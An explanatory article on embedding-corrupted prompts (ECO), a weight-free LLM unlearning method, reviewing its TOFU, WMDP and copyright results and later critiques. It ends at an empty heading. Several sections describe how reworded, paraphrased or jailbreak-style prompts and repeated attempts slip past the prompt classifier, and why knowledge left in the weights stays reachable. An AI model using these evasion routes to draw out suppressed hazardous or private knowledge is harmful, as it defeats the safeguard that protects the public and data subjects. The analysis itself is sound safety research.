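# Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO): unlearning in language models without changing their weights

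## Unlearning judged by a model's answers

Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO) is a method for making a large language model answer as if it had never learned about a chosen topic, without changing the model. A small classifier flags prompts about the topic, and ECO corrupts the numerical form of those prompts before the model processes them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), of the University of California, Santa Cruz, described the method in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. They released the paper in June 2024, revised it in October and presented it in December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

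ECO is a method of machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model either behave as if it had never been trained on certain data or become the model it would have been without that data. ECO aims only to change the model's behaviour.

### Why make a model forget

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it private, dangerous or under copyright. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, lets people request the deletion of their personal data in certain circumstances. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), gives this right as one motive for the field. Another is the lawsuit in which the New York Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of training models on its articles.

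Liu and colleagues set a different goal for each kind of material. If someone asks about a person whose details ended up in the training data, the model should refuse or answer incorrectly. If someone asks for hazardous knowledge, the model should not help, but it should still answer questions on harmless related subjects well. If someone pastes in part of a copyrighted passage, the model should not recite the rest. They also want unlearning to be fast, because a model with many users can keep leaking the material until it is fixed.

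### The model that never saw the data

The forget set is the training data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Researchers judge unlearning against the retained model, which is the model a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a retained model may still answer a question about the forgotten topic correctly if the same fact also appears in the retain set. If it lacks the fact, it may give a plausible but made-up answer. Successful unlearning therefore means matching the retained model's answers, including its mistakes and lucky guesses, and a system that scores zero on every forget question may not match them.

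Building the retained model would settle the matter, but this is rarely practical for a large model. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, write that rising training costs rule out retraining in response to deletion requests. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. A developer can make retraining cheaper by splitting the data into parts, saving copies of the model trained on different parts, and restarting from a copy that was not trained on the offending text. The developer must plan this before training begins, so it cannot be applied to a model that already exists.

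### Changing the weights or guarding the model

Most unlearning methods change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold the model's knowledge. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the text in the forget set less probable. It has no built-in stopping point, and Ren and colleagues report that it is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage the model's other abilities. Many variants therefore add a second term that keeps training the model on the retain set.

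Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent. It pushes down the probability of a forget-set answer, but pushes less as that probability falls further below the one the original model gave. According to Ren and colleagues, NPO's inventors proved that it moves the model away from its starting point exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce as it reads text. RMU trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a fixed random direction, which gives the later layers little usable information. Although RMU changes weights, Ren and colleagues class it as suppression, which keeps knowledge out of the model's answers, rather than removal, which takes knowledge out of the weights.

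Guardrails leave the model's weights unchanged. One kind is an instruction in the prompt. The instruction Liu and colleagues used as a comparison told the model that it knew absolutely nothing about certain authors or subjects and should answer questions about them incorrectly. Another kind is a filter, which screens the user's prompt or censors the model's draft answer. Qiu and colleagues consider these simple guardrails effective and say they need few resources, but are possibly vulnerable to malicious users. Instructions also work only on models that follow instructions well, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that they make models worse at ordinary tasks. Dorna and colleagues object more broadly that methods that detect sensitive prompts one topic at a time become impractical as deletion requests accumulate, and this objection also applies to ECO.

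Liu and colleagues see two weaknesses in the weight-changing methods. They need more computation for larger models, and they suffer from knowledge entanglement, the blurred boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. In one experiment on entanglement, they tried to make Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, forget law while keeping jurisprudence, the theory of law. RMU cut accuracy on multiple-choice law questions from 45.0% to 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on jurisprudence also fell, from 74.1% to 37.0%.

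### Weak unlearning

ECO's standard of success is weak unlearning, a term that Liu and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Thomas Baumhauer, Pascal Schöttle and Matthias Zeppelzauer. It concerns only what comes out of the system. The tester first chooses a set of metrics, each of which turns outputs into a number that is never negative, such as accuracy or similarity to a reference text. For every metric *m* in the set, the following should hold:

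E[*m*(output of the unlearned system)] / E[*m*(output of the retained model)] ≈ 1

E is the expected value, in practice the average over many prompts. The ratio should be near 1 when measured separately on forget-set prompts, retain-set prompts and general prompts unlike either. If the groups were pooled, good results on the many harmless prompts could hide a failure on the few forget-set prompts.

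Suppose the retained model gets 30% of the forget questions right. An unlearned system that gets 60% right has a ratio of 2 and still shows knowledge it should have lost. One that gets none right has a ratio of 0 and also fails. Liu and colleagues do not have the classifier trigger a stock refusal because a model that had never seen the forget set would be very unlikely to respond that way.

The definition does not specify how close to 1 counts as "near 1". Because it compares averages, two systems can match on accuracy while getting different questions right. The result also depends heavily on the choice of metrics. The retained model usually does not exist, so its score has to be estimated. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues suggest using the score of random guessing.

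Unlearning in weight space is far more demanding. Yoon and colleagues define its exact form as a procedure that produces the same probability distribution over weights as retraining on the retain set. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate forms allow a small distance between the two distributions. One popular form borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It requires that the probability of any outcome under one procedure be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. Liu and colleagues drop the requirement that the weand distributions match, even approximately. ECO keeps the original weights, so it could not pass a test that compared its weights with the retained model's.

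Judging unlearning by outputs alone makes sense only if users don't have the model's weights. Liu and colleagues assume that people reach the model through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets other software send it prompts. These users see the text that comes back and perhaps the logits, the raw scores the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). In their NeurIPS slides, Liu and colleagues write that ECO "does not work for open-weight models", meaning those that anyone can download. Someone with the weights could run the model without the classifier.

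### What the tests measure

Liu and colleagues tested ECO on invented biographies, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text.

The biographies come from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes it as a set of 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from this dataset. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on all 4,000 questions, then tried to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. They also fine-tuned separate copies on the remainder alone, so TOFU provides a real retained model for comparison, at least for the fine-tuning data.

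TOFU's measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For each forget question, this is the geometric mean of the model's length-adjusted probabilities for several wrong answers, divided by its length-adjusted probability for a paraphrase of the right answer. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the right one gets 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that the model knows the fact. A model that doesn't know it should give a ratio around 1.

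A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retained model's. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A low value means that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance. A high value means that the test found no difference, which does not prove that the models behave alike, particularly when the forget set is 1% of TOFU and the test uses only 40 questions.

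Model utility, the companion score, measures how well the model retains what it should still know. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio and the word overlap with a reference answer, each calculated for the remaining fictitious authors, for real authors and for facts about the world. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest values, so a collapse in one area lowers the score sharply even when the other results are good.

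WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit. Unlearning counts as successful if accuracy is near 25%, the level of chance. To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes the law and jurisprudence questions above. They also trained a simple classifier to pick out the correct option from the model's logits, since knowledge might survive there even when the model answers wrongly. After successful unlearning, the classifier should also do no better than chance.

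WMDP uses models as their developers released them, without fine-tuning on a known forget set. No retained model is available, so the 25% target stands in for one. That target may be too low, since a model that had never read anything hazardous might still rule out some options using general science. Yoon and colleagues therefore describe WMDP as a measure of how far a capability has fallen, not of whether a model matches a retrained one.

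Liu and colleagues used *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and BBC News articles from February 2024 for the copyright task. They fine-tuned models on these texts until the models could reproduce passages, and used the version from before fine-tuning as the retained model. They compared the first 256 tokens of each output with the original passage, using four measures of text similarity. Some count shared words and phrases, while one, BERTScore, compares meaning. The average similarity gap is the average absolute difference between the unlearned system's scores and the retained model's, so 0 is ideal. Because gibberish could score well, they also checked that the output was still fluent and varied.

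TOFU and WMDP, both from 2024, are still widely used. Qiu and colleagues list 31 studies that used TOFU and 17 that used WMDP, more than for any other unlearning benchmark. Dorna and colleagues name these two and MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, as the most cited and used in the field. Yu, Jiang and colleagues write in *K-Bench* (2026) that the same three still dominate evaluation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests new methods on TOFU and WMDP.

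However, researchers increasingly question what the scores mean. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that neither TOFU nor WMDP tests whether attacks can recover the forgotten knowledge. Yu and colleagues object that these benchmarks check only one output channel, usually the final answer, where a refusal can be mistaken for forgetting. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that reported results vary with the choice of forget target, retained data and recovery tests.

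Individual metrics have problems too. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without them, then tested how well various metrics distinguished the two groups. Word overlap with the reference answer scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. TOFU's forget quality has the advantage of comparing the unlearned model directly with a retained model. Liu and colleagues kept this comparison, but Yoon and colleagues observe that several papers since TOFU use the benchmark without it and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

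## Results on three tasks and the claim to scale to 100 models

Liu and colleagues report that ECO makes a model forget almost perfectly on all three tasks while barely harming its other abilities. The model's scores on harmless questions largely support the claim about other abilities. How closely the model resembles a retained model depends on the task, the type of corruption and the metric.

### Fictitious authors

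TOFU offers the clearest comparison because it has a real retained model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has seven billion weights, after forgetting 10% of the material. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. On TOFU, ECO corrupts only the embeddings of names in a flagged prompt. Zero-out ECO sets some of the numbers in these embeddings to zero, while random-noise ECO adds random amounts to them. NPO-RT is NPO with further training on the retain set, and it had the highest utility of the three NPO variants. The last two columns are for the forget questions. ROUGE-L measures how much of the true answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer.

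| System | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of true answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000 | 0.6257 | 0.9897 | 0.9738 |
| Retained model | 1.0000 | 0.6097 | 0.1476 | 0.3951 |
| NPO-RT | 0.0783 | 0.4997 | 0.1207 | 0.2380 |
| ECO, zero-out | 0.9674 | 0.6243 | 0.0998 | 0.3067 |
| ECO, random noise | 0.5812 | 0.6229 | 0.0003 | 0.0784 |
| Stock refusals | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.0210 |

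Zero-out ECO is far ahead on forget quality and utility. NPO does better when there is less to forget. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, its basic form reached a forget quality of 0.7659, but its utility fell to 0.4532. Plain gradient ascent reduced utility to zero at 5% and 10%.

ECO slightly lowered ROUGE-L on questions about world facts, from 0.8917 to 0.8746. It passes unflagged prompts to the original model unchanged, so a harmless question can get a different answer only if the classifier flags it. ECO must therefore have corrupted a few of these questions, although Liu and colleagues report no false positives (harmless prompts that the classifier flags) on TOFU.

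ECO's results in the last two columns are weaker. Weak unlearning requires the ratio of the unlearned system's score to the retained model's to be near 1 for every chosen metric. For random-noise ECO, the ratio is 0.002 on the probability of the true answer and 0.20 on ROUGE-L. Zero-out ECO does better, with ratios of 0.68 and 0.78. NPO-RT comes closer to 1 than either on probability, at 0.82, but not on ROUGE-L. When the task was to forget only 1% of the material, zero-out ECO's ROUGE-L was higher than the retained model's (0.5182 against 0.3832), so its answers still overlapped too much with the true ones.

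Forget quality can be high despite these differences because it depends only on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one. Suppose the retained model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.10 and the right answer 0.15, for a ratio of 0.67. If corruption makes all these answers a thousand times less likely, the ratio is still 0.67, even though the model would now almost never produce any of them. Similarly, random noise gave an average truth ratio of 0.6903, close to the retained model's 0.6800, but made the true answer about 500 times less probable than in the retained model.

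In the sample answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat under ECO invented the name "Rohan Miller" when asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, the kind of confident mistake a retained model might make. When asked which awards the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa had won, it replied: "? I'm just an award giver." Its answer to another question was blank. For comparison, *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints answers from a retained Llama-2-7B. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a civil engineer, that model gave a wrong but fluent and relevant answer, calling him "a respected teacher in their hometown".

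The type of corruption also matters more than the main text of the ECO paper suggests, where Liu and colleagues write that the method is insensitive to this choice. In an appendix test, they changed the type of corruption without retuning its strength, σ. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% forgotten, forget quality ranged from 0.0000 for one form of random noise to 0.9939 for one form of zeroing. They conclude that tuning the strength is important. Reversing the sign of every number in the names' embeddings failed for a different reason. At 1% forgotten, it raised the average truth ratio to 0.8707, well above the retained model's 0.6919, and forget quality fell to 0.0002.

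To tune σ, Liu and colleagues look for the strength that brings the model's outputs closest to a target, such as an estimate of the retained model's score. In one test they replaced the targets suited to each task with a general one, a set of 100 generated refusals and statements of ignorance. Forget quality on TOFU fell only from 0.9674 to 0.9188. This target makes ECO easier to set up when no retained model is available. The small drop also confirms that forget quality depends little on the wording of the answers, since a retained model would seldom refuse.

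### Corrupted prompts or plain refusals

If the classifier works, a developer could simply return "I don't know" whenever it flags a prompt. Liu and colleagues reject this partly for privacy reasons, because a stock refusal could reveal to an attacker that the system had been trained to recognise a particular person. They also show that such refusals are a poor match for the retained model's output, with a ROUGE-L of 0.0210 on TOFU.

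Deng and colleagues found the same on their own copy of Llama-2-7B, with 1% of the data forgotten. They assumed a perfect filter that replaced every sensitive answer with "I'm not sure". Forget quality was 0.0002, and ROUGE-L was 0.0, compared with 0.4080 for the retained model.

These results support using ECO to imitate a retained model, especially in its zero-out form. The evidence for random noise is much weaker, since its ROUGE-L of 0.0784 is closer to the refusals' score than to the retained model's. The privacy argument also requires the corrupted answers to look natural. An attacker who receives an empty reply or a remark about being an award giver may well suspect that something has intervened. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people or programs could tell ECO's answers from a retained model's.

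### Copyrighted passages

On the copyright task, with the open model OLMo-7B, ECO reduced the average similarity gap on BBC News from 71.2 to 1.5, where 0 is ideal. The next best method, which trained the model on the retain set and on random combinations of text, left a gap of 3.9, and stock refusals left a gap of 11.3.

On *Harry Potter*, ECO's gap was 2.1, larger than the 1.0 that KL minimization reached. KL minimization applies gradient ascent to the forget set and penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions on the retain set. But it also reduced the model's general ability, lowering average accuracy on eleven standard benchmarks from 52.6% to 47.4%, while ECO left it unchanged.

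Liu and colleagues also credit ECO with more varied text. On *Harry Potter*, 51.1% of the tokens in its output were distinct, against 22.8% for KL minimization. However, the retained model's figure was 18.0%, so if the aim is to imitate that model, KL minimization's more repetitive output is the better match.

The pattern varied across the 19 models in the full copyright experiment. On BBC News, ECO had the smallest gap with Gemma-2B and GPT-J. KL minimization had a smaller gap than ECO with Gemma-7B, InternLM2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the models lost some general ability each time. ECO's worst result among these was on Llama-2-7B, with a gap of 11.3 against 2.7 for KL minimization. ECO kept the articles from leaking there, but its output was much less like them than that of the retained model, which had never read them. Their BERTScores, which compare meaning, were 44.3 for ECO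 and 75.1 for the retained model.

### Hazardous knowledge and neighbouring subjects

WMDP produces ECO's most striking numbers. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that Zephyr-7B answered correctly:

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 63.2 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
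| RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

RMU reduced accuracy almost to chance in biology and cybersecurity but hardly affected it in chemistry. Liu and colleagues, who used the models released by RMU's inventors, suggest that the available training data may explain this difference. RMU was also somewhat less effective on two larger models. On Mixtral-8x7B, for example, accuracy was 32.0% in biology and 31.4% in cybersecurity after RMU, compared with 25.0% and 26.4% after ECO.

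ECO also passed the test for knowledge hidden in the logits. On Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B, the classifier trained on the logits recovered many correct answers from the original models, but did no better than chance when ECO corrupted the prompts.

The MMLU experiment tested whether ECO could separate closely related subjects. It cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy in economics from 58.1% to 20.6% and left econometrics at 47.4%. In law it cut accuracy from 45.0% to 24.5% and left jurisprudence at 74.1%. RMU, which had halved the jurisprudence score, also reduced econometrics to 41.2%. ECO avoids this damage because it only has to tell the questions apart with a classifier, not disentangle the two subjects inside the model.

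The unchanged scores on neighbouring subjects may be slightly too good. Liu and colleagues elsewhere list eight false positives among the 108 jurisprudence questions. If ECO had reduced the model to guessing on those eight, accuracy would have dropped by nearly four percentage points. The unchanged 74.1% therefore probably comes from a different version of the classifier. Even a four-point loss would be much smaller than RMU's 37-point loss.

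### One hundred models

The claim to scale rests on repeating these multiple-choice tests on more models. Liu and colleagues tuned σ once, on Zephyr-7B, using 100 questions and answers that GPT-4 generated. They then used the same value on 78 general models and 22 models specialised in biology, chemistry or programming. (The appendix's text gives 68 general models, but its table lists 78.) The models ranged from half a billion weights to 236 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V2-Chat.

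With ECO, every model fell to about chance on WMDP. Across the general models, average accuracy dropped from 64.3% to 25.0% in biology, from 46.3% to 24.7% in chemistry and from 42.4% to 25.2% in cybersecurity. No individual score was above 27.7%. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, also fell from 79.2% to 23.7% in biology. By comparison, the instruction to answer incorrectly left the general models' biology average at 55.5% and lowered their average on the general benchmarks from 61.3% to 52.7%.

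The classifier runs on the prompt before the language model does, and its output is the same whichever model follows. If it doesn't flag a harmless question, each model gives exactly the answer it would have given without ECO. The unchanged scores on harmless questions across the 100 models are therefore mostly repeated evidence about a single classifier rather than 100 independent confirmations.

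The chance-level scores also have a common cause: none of the models can read the corrupted question. A model that cannot read a four-option question will score about 25%, whatever its size or knowledge. For example, when Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of an entire prompt to zero, Llama-3-70B-Instruct responded, "There is no text to repeat. The input is empty."

On the economics questions, several models scored exactly 35.8%, noticeably above the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues examined the predictions and found that corruption had biased these models towards answer D. The score reflected how often D was correct, which was about 35% of the time.

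The WMDP results contain similar coincidences. OLMo-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini-4k and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat come from different developers, and their original biology scores ranged from 55.7% to 73.0%. Under ECO, all three scored 24.7% in biology, 23.5% in chemistry and 26.6% in cybersecurity. One would expect identical scores if all three models always chose the same letter.

The experiment shows that a noise level tuned on one model was strong enough for all 100, though it might have been too weak for some because models differ in the size and scale of their embeddings. Developers therefore don't need to tune σ again for multiple-choice questions. However, making prompts unreadable is easier than making a model answer like its retained counterpart, and only matching the retained model would meet the definition of weak unlearning on open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues compared ECO with real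 retained models on two models for TOFU and 19 for copyright, where the results were less uniform.

### What "no additional cost" covers

The abstract of the ECO paper states that the method incurs "no additional cost as the number of parameters increases". This is true of the setup. The developer trains a small classifier, which is the same size whether it is used with a model of one billion weights or 200 billion, and can reuse a σ tuned on a small model. RMU and NPO need more compute as the model grows.

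The claim does not cover the computation needed to run the model. A flagged prompt still goes through the whole network, in corrupted form, whereas a stock refusal would skip that step. Retuning σ also requires running the model repeatedly to compare corruption strengths. Testing is slow too. Liu and colleagues report that their longest experiments on models with more than 100 billion weights typically took two to five days. The claim also does not cover adding topics. In the MMLU experiment, economics, law and physics each needed a separate classifier.

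The classifier also delays each answer. Liu and colleagues measured the delay on Llama-2-7B, using a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip, to process four prompts at a time. In most cases it was no more than 21 milliseconds per prompt. This is negligible for long passages, such as a continuation of *Harry Potter*, which took almost three seconds to generate. It matters more for short multiple-choice questions, and in chemistry the response time rose from 17 to 23 milliseconds. The delay was longest on the TOFU forget set, where ECO runs a second classifier to find the names in a flagged prompt. This added 85 milliseconds and roughly doubled the response time. With a larger language model, these delays would stay the same and make up a smaller share of the response time.

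### Later comparisons and accumulating requests

Independent measurements of ECO are harder to find than citations of it. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, use it as a baseline on TOFU. Their method averages a model's internal activations over questions about an author and blocks any prompt whose activations are similar enough to that average. It needs no training and no retain set, which they count as advantages over ECO. With 10% forgotten, they report a utility of 62.35 and a ROUGE-L of 6.94 for ECO, on a scale of 0 to 100, against 61.34 and 19.54 for their own method.

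The ECO scores that Chytas and Singh list probably come from the original experiments rather than a replication. Their scores for 1% and 5% forgotten are identical to those that Liu and colleagues published for the sign-reversing variant, whose forget quality was close to zero. Several scores for gradient ascent and other baselines also match the ECO paper. Chytas and Singh treat a lower ROUGE-L as better, so a system gets credit for scoring far below the retained model.

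Deng and colleagues describe ECO but do not test it, even though they include ECO's first author, Chris Yuhao Liu. Their system, GUARD, also begins with a prompt classifier. It then finds the most similar answer in the forget set and stops the model from using that answer's key phrases. On Llama-2-7B with 10% forgotten, GUARD's results are almost the reverse of random-noise ECO's. Its ROUGE-L of 0.3970 nearly equals the retained model's 0.4082, but its forget quality is below 0.000001. Both measures are needed because a system can match the retained model on one and be far from it on the other.

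A deployed system would also have to handle a growing list of things to forget, and Dorna and colleagues expect this to make topic-by-topic detection impractical. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence against this, though for a different filter. ICCU groups the examples in each request to forget by meaning and has a language model summarise each group as a written rule. When a prompt arrives, ICCU first checks whether it is close to any group. If so, a language model reads the most relevant rules and decides whether to refuse.

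Pan and Wang gave ICCU 20 successive requests from TOFU. Its refusal rate for each earlier request stayed essentially the same as new ones arrived, and it still refused few questions from the retain set. It refused 1.3% to 3.0% of MMLU questions with the WMDP rules for a single subject active, and 3.1% with the rules for all three. ICCU took 116 to 204 milliseconds on a hazardous question, which is slower than ECO's classifier, though Pan and Wang used different models and equipment.

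So a filter can handle at least 20 requests and still apply the earlier ones. ICCU does this with one shared set of rules and no training, while ECO would need either a new classifier for each target or repeated retraining of a shared one. With separate classifiers, false positives would also add up. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, 100 of them would together flag almost 10%. Liu and colleagues used the same set of targets for all 100 models and did not test how ECO performs with 100 targets on a single model.

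## Missed prompts and knowledge left in the weights

ECO leaves the knowledge to be unlearned in the model's weights and relies on the prompt classifier to keep it out of the answers. If the classifier misses a prompt, the original model answers with its full knowledge. The two main objections to ECO, missed prompts and knowledge left in the weights, are therefore connected. RMU avoids this problem because every prompt runs through the altered network.

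Even a modest miss rate would erase ECO's advantage over RMU on WMDP. Zephyr-7B answers 64.2% of the biology questions correctly without unlearning, 29.7% with RMU and 24.7% with ECO. If the missed questions were about as hard as the others, ECO would do no better than RMU once its classifier missed one biology question in eight, or about one cybersecurity question in five.

### A shortcut in the test format

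Thaker, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made small changes to standard test questions to see whether unlearning methods still worked (*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, October 2024). They assumed that users were asking ordinary questions about the topic, not attacking the model.

The software that runs WMDP and MMLU puts a line naming the topic above each question. MMLU topics often include the word "college", as in "college biology", and WMDP topics do not. Thaker and colleagues found that the first version of ECO's classifier had learned to separate the two sets by this line. When they removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. Real users do not begin their questions this way, so the classifier's results on the benchmark were poor evidence of how well it would work on their prompts.

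Liu and colleagues had guarded against a related shortcut. Most of their harmless training questions had no topic line, so the classifier could have learned to flag every question that had one. They added 285 harmless questions with topic lines, but the classifier could still learn which topics were harmless.

The MMLU experiments used the same format. Liu and colleagues trained the economics, law and physics classifiers on 10 to 15 examples of the subject to forget, yet none of the three missed any of its hundreds of test questions. Thaker and colleagues did not examine these classifiers, but a line that names the subject would make the questions easy to classify. Such a line may also explain why ECO left the jurisprudence score unchanged.

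In their revised version, Liu and colleagues generated 3,000 new synthetic questions, left out the topic line and trained a new classifier. The WMDP scores appear to have barely changed. The chemistry score was 26.5% on Zephyr-7B in the first version and 26.6% in an experiment added in the revision. This would be expected if both classifiers flagged nearly every WMDP question, because the score would then depend only on the corruption. In that case, the score can't be used to tell which cue a classifier relies on.

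Thaker and colleagues also trained their own classifier, using half of the WMDP and MMLU questions. On the other half, their system reduced biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.7%, about as far as RMU did, but cybersecurity accuracy only from 44.0% to 39.8%. When they instead trained the classifier on the articles supplied with WMDP, it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, probably because the articles look so different from the questions. They conclude that a classifier can be viable on this benchmark, but needs access to the kind of question it will be used on.

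### Questions about two people

Another test joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. In one example, a retrained model responded as intended, with a vague, wrong answer about the forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and the correct name of the retained author, Adwoa Ampomah, but the model with ECO named both.

More often, ECO made the opposite mistake. Thaker and colleagues scored answers to the retained questions, both asked alone and paired with a forgotten one. ECO's scores fell sharply in the pairs. Their reading of the outputs suggested that ECO tended to treat the whole prompt as one to forget. A method that trains the model to refuse had the same problem. Gradient ascent scored lower on the retained questions asked alone, but pairing hardly changed its scores.

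ECO fails when a prompt asks about both a forgotten author and a retained one, because it makes one decision for the whole prompt. If the classifier lets the prompt through, the model reveals what it knows about the forgotten author. If the classifier flags the prompt, the corruption can also spoil the answer about the retained author. On TOFU, ECO corrupts only names, but its name detector detects names in general and isn't set up to exclude the retained author's. A system would have to classify each part of the prompt separately to behave like the retrained model.

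Weak unlearning is measured separately on forget-set, retain-set and general prompts. A prompt that mixes forget-set and retain-set content belongs to none of these groups, so ECO can pass all three checks and still fail on it.

### How often the classifier misses

On TOFU, Liu and colleagues report no misses and no false positives. But they trained and tested the classifier on the same forget questions, as TOFU's design allows, and those questions are easy to recognise. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that only searched the question and answer for the full names of forgotten authors. It caught every forget question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% in the 10% task, without blocking any retained question. Its only miss was a question and answer that gave just the author's last name.

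To test ECO on harder prompts, Liu and colleagues had people rewrite forget-set prompts, using methods such as paraphrasing, adding irrelevant text, reducing the prompt to keywords and choosing wording meant to get around safeguards. At worst, the TOFU classifier missed 7.52% of the prompts. After they trained it on additional difficult prompts written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but on none of the human-written test prompts, its worst miss rate fell to 1.75%.

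These rates are low for a single question, but users can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 7.52% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would get through 54% of the time. With a 1.75% chance, that would fall to 16%. A classifier that catches one version of a question will probably catch similar ones, so real attempts are not independent, but the miss rate per prompt still understates the risk from a persistent user.

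Such leaks can be hard to see in an average score, and can even improve it. With 10% of TOFU forgotten, zero-out ECO had a ROUGE-L of 0.3067, compared with 0.3951 for the retained model and 0.9738 for the original. If the classifier let 7.52% of the forget questions through and the original model answered them as well as usual, ECO's average would rise to about 0.36. That is closer to the retained model's score, so ECO would appear better at unlearning by this metric even though it sometimes revealed the true answer.

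The classifier did much worse when it had few examples of one kind of hazard. Liu and colleagues trained a WMDP classifier on 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and only two chemistry questions. The classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is one to forget, and they compared three rules for turning its output into a decision. The tuned threshold flags a prompt only if the probability passes a chosen cut-off.

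| Rule | Forget questions missed | Harmless exam questions flagged | General test questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely forget than not | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned threshold | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |

Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled examples to decide how unlikely a label must look before the classifier can rule it out. If both "forget" and "retain" remain possible, ECO treats the prompt as one to forget. This more than halved the misses compared with the tuned threshold, but flagged many more harmless questions. Liu and colleagues recommend considering conformal prediction where the risk is high. The trade-off matters especially for hazardous knowledge, because a developer may not anticipate every kind of question someone could ask.

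Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier processes only a limited length of text, so it can miss part of a long prompt. They suggest checking long prompts in overlapping sections and flagging the whole prompt if any section looks suspicious. They trained their BBC News classifier only on headlines, and say it would need training on individual sentences to resist more sophisticated attempts to extract the articles.

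### A gate based on similarity

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a system that also leaves the weights unchanged and has a similar weak point. It is unrelated to the GUARD system of Deng and colleagues. Before deployment, GUARD-IT groups the forget-set texts by meaning and records the language model's average activations for each group. When a prompt arrives, a small separate model measures how similar it is to each group. If the similarity is high enough, GUARD-IT turns the language model's activations at one early layer away from the forgotten material. Otherwise the language model runs as usual.

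Turani and colleagues tested this gate on the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU. It missed 14% of the plain forget questions and fired on 1% of unrelated ones. When they wrapped the forget questions in seven kinds of text meant to get around safeguards, it missed 26%. Both miss rates are far higher than those of ECO's classifier in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The rewordings differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that ECO gains something from training its classifier. GUARD-IT's gate needs no training, so adding new requests takes less work.

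Turani and colleagues also ran ECO on three Llama models, with much worse results than in the original experiments. Their main forgetting score combines four measures of how well a model still knows the forgotten answers, and a higher score means more forgetting. Retained models scored between 0.61 and 0.65. ECO scored between 0.15 and 0.26 on the models with one billion and three billion weights, and 0.08 on the one with eight billion. On the smallest model, ECO reduced utility from 0.60 to 0.50 with 1% forgotten, and to 0.42 with 5% forgotten.

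The loss of utility is hard to reconcile with the original results, because ECO affects a harmless prompt only if the classifier flags it. The classifier must have flagged many harmless prompts here, or the setup differed in some other way. The low forgetting scores could come from missed prompts, from corruption that was too weak for these models, or from both. Turani and colleagues were comparing ECO with their own method, GUARD-IT, which did far better on the same score. Still, their results are a reason to doubt that ECO works for open-ended answers on a new model without careful tuning.

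### Is suppression unlearning?

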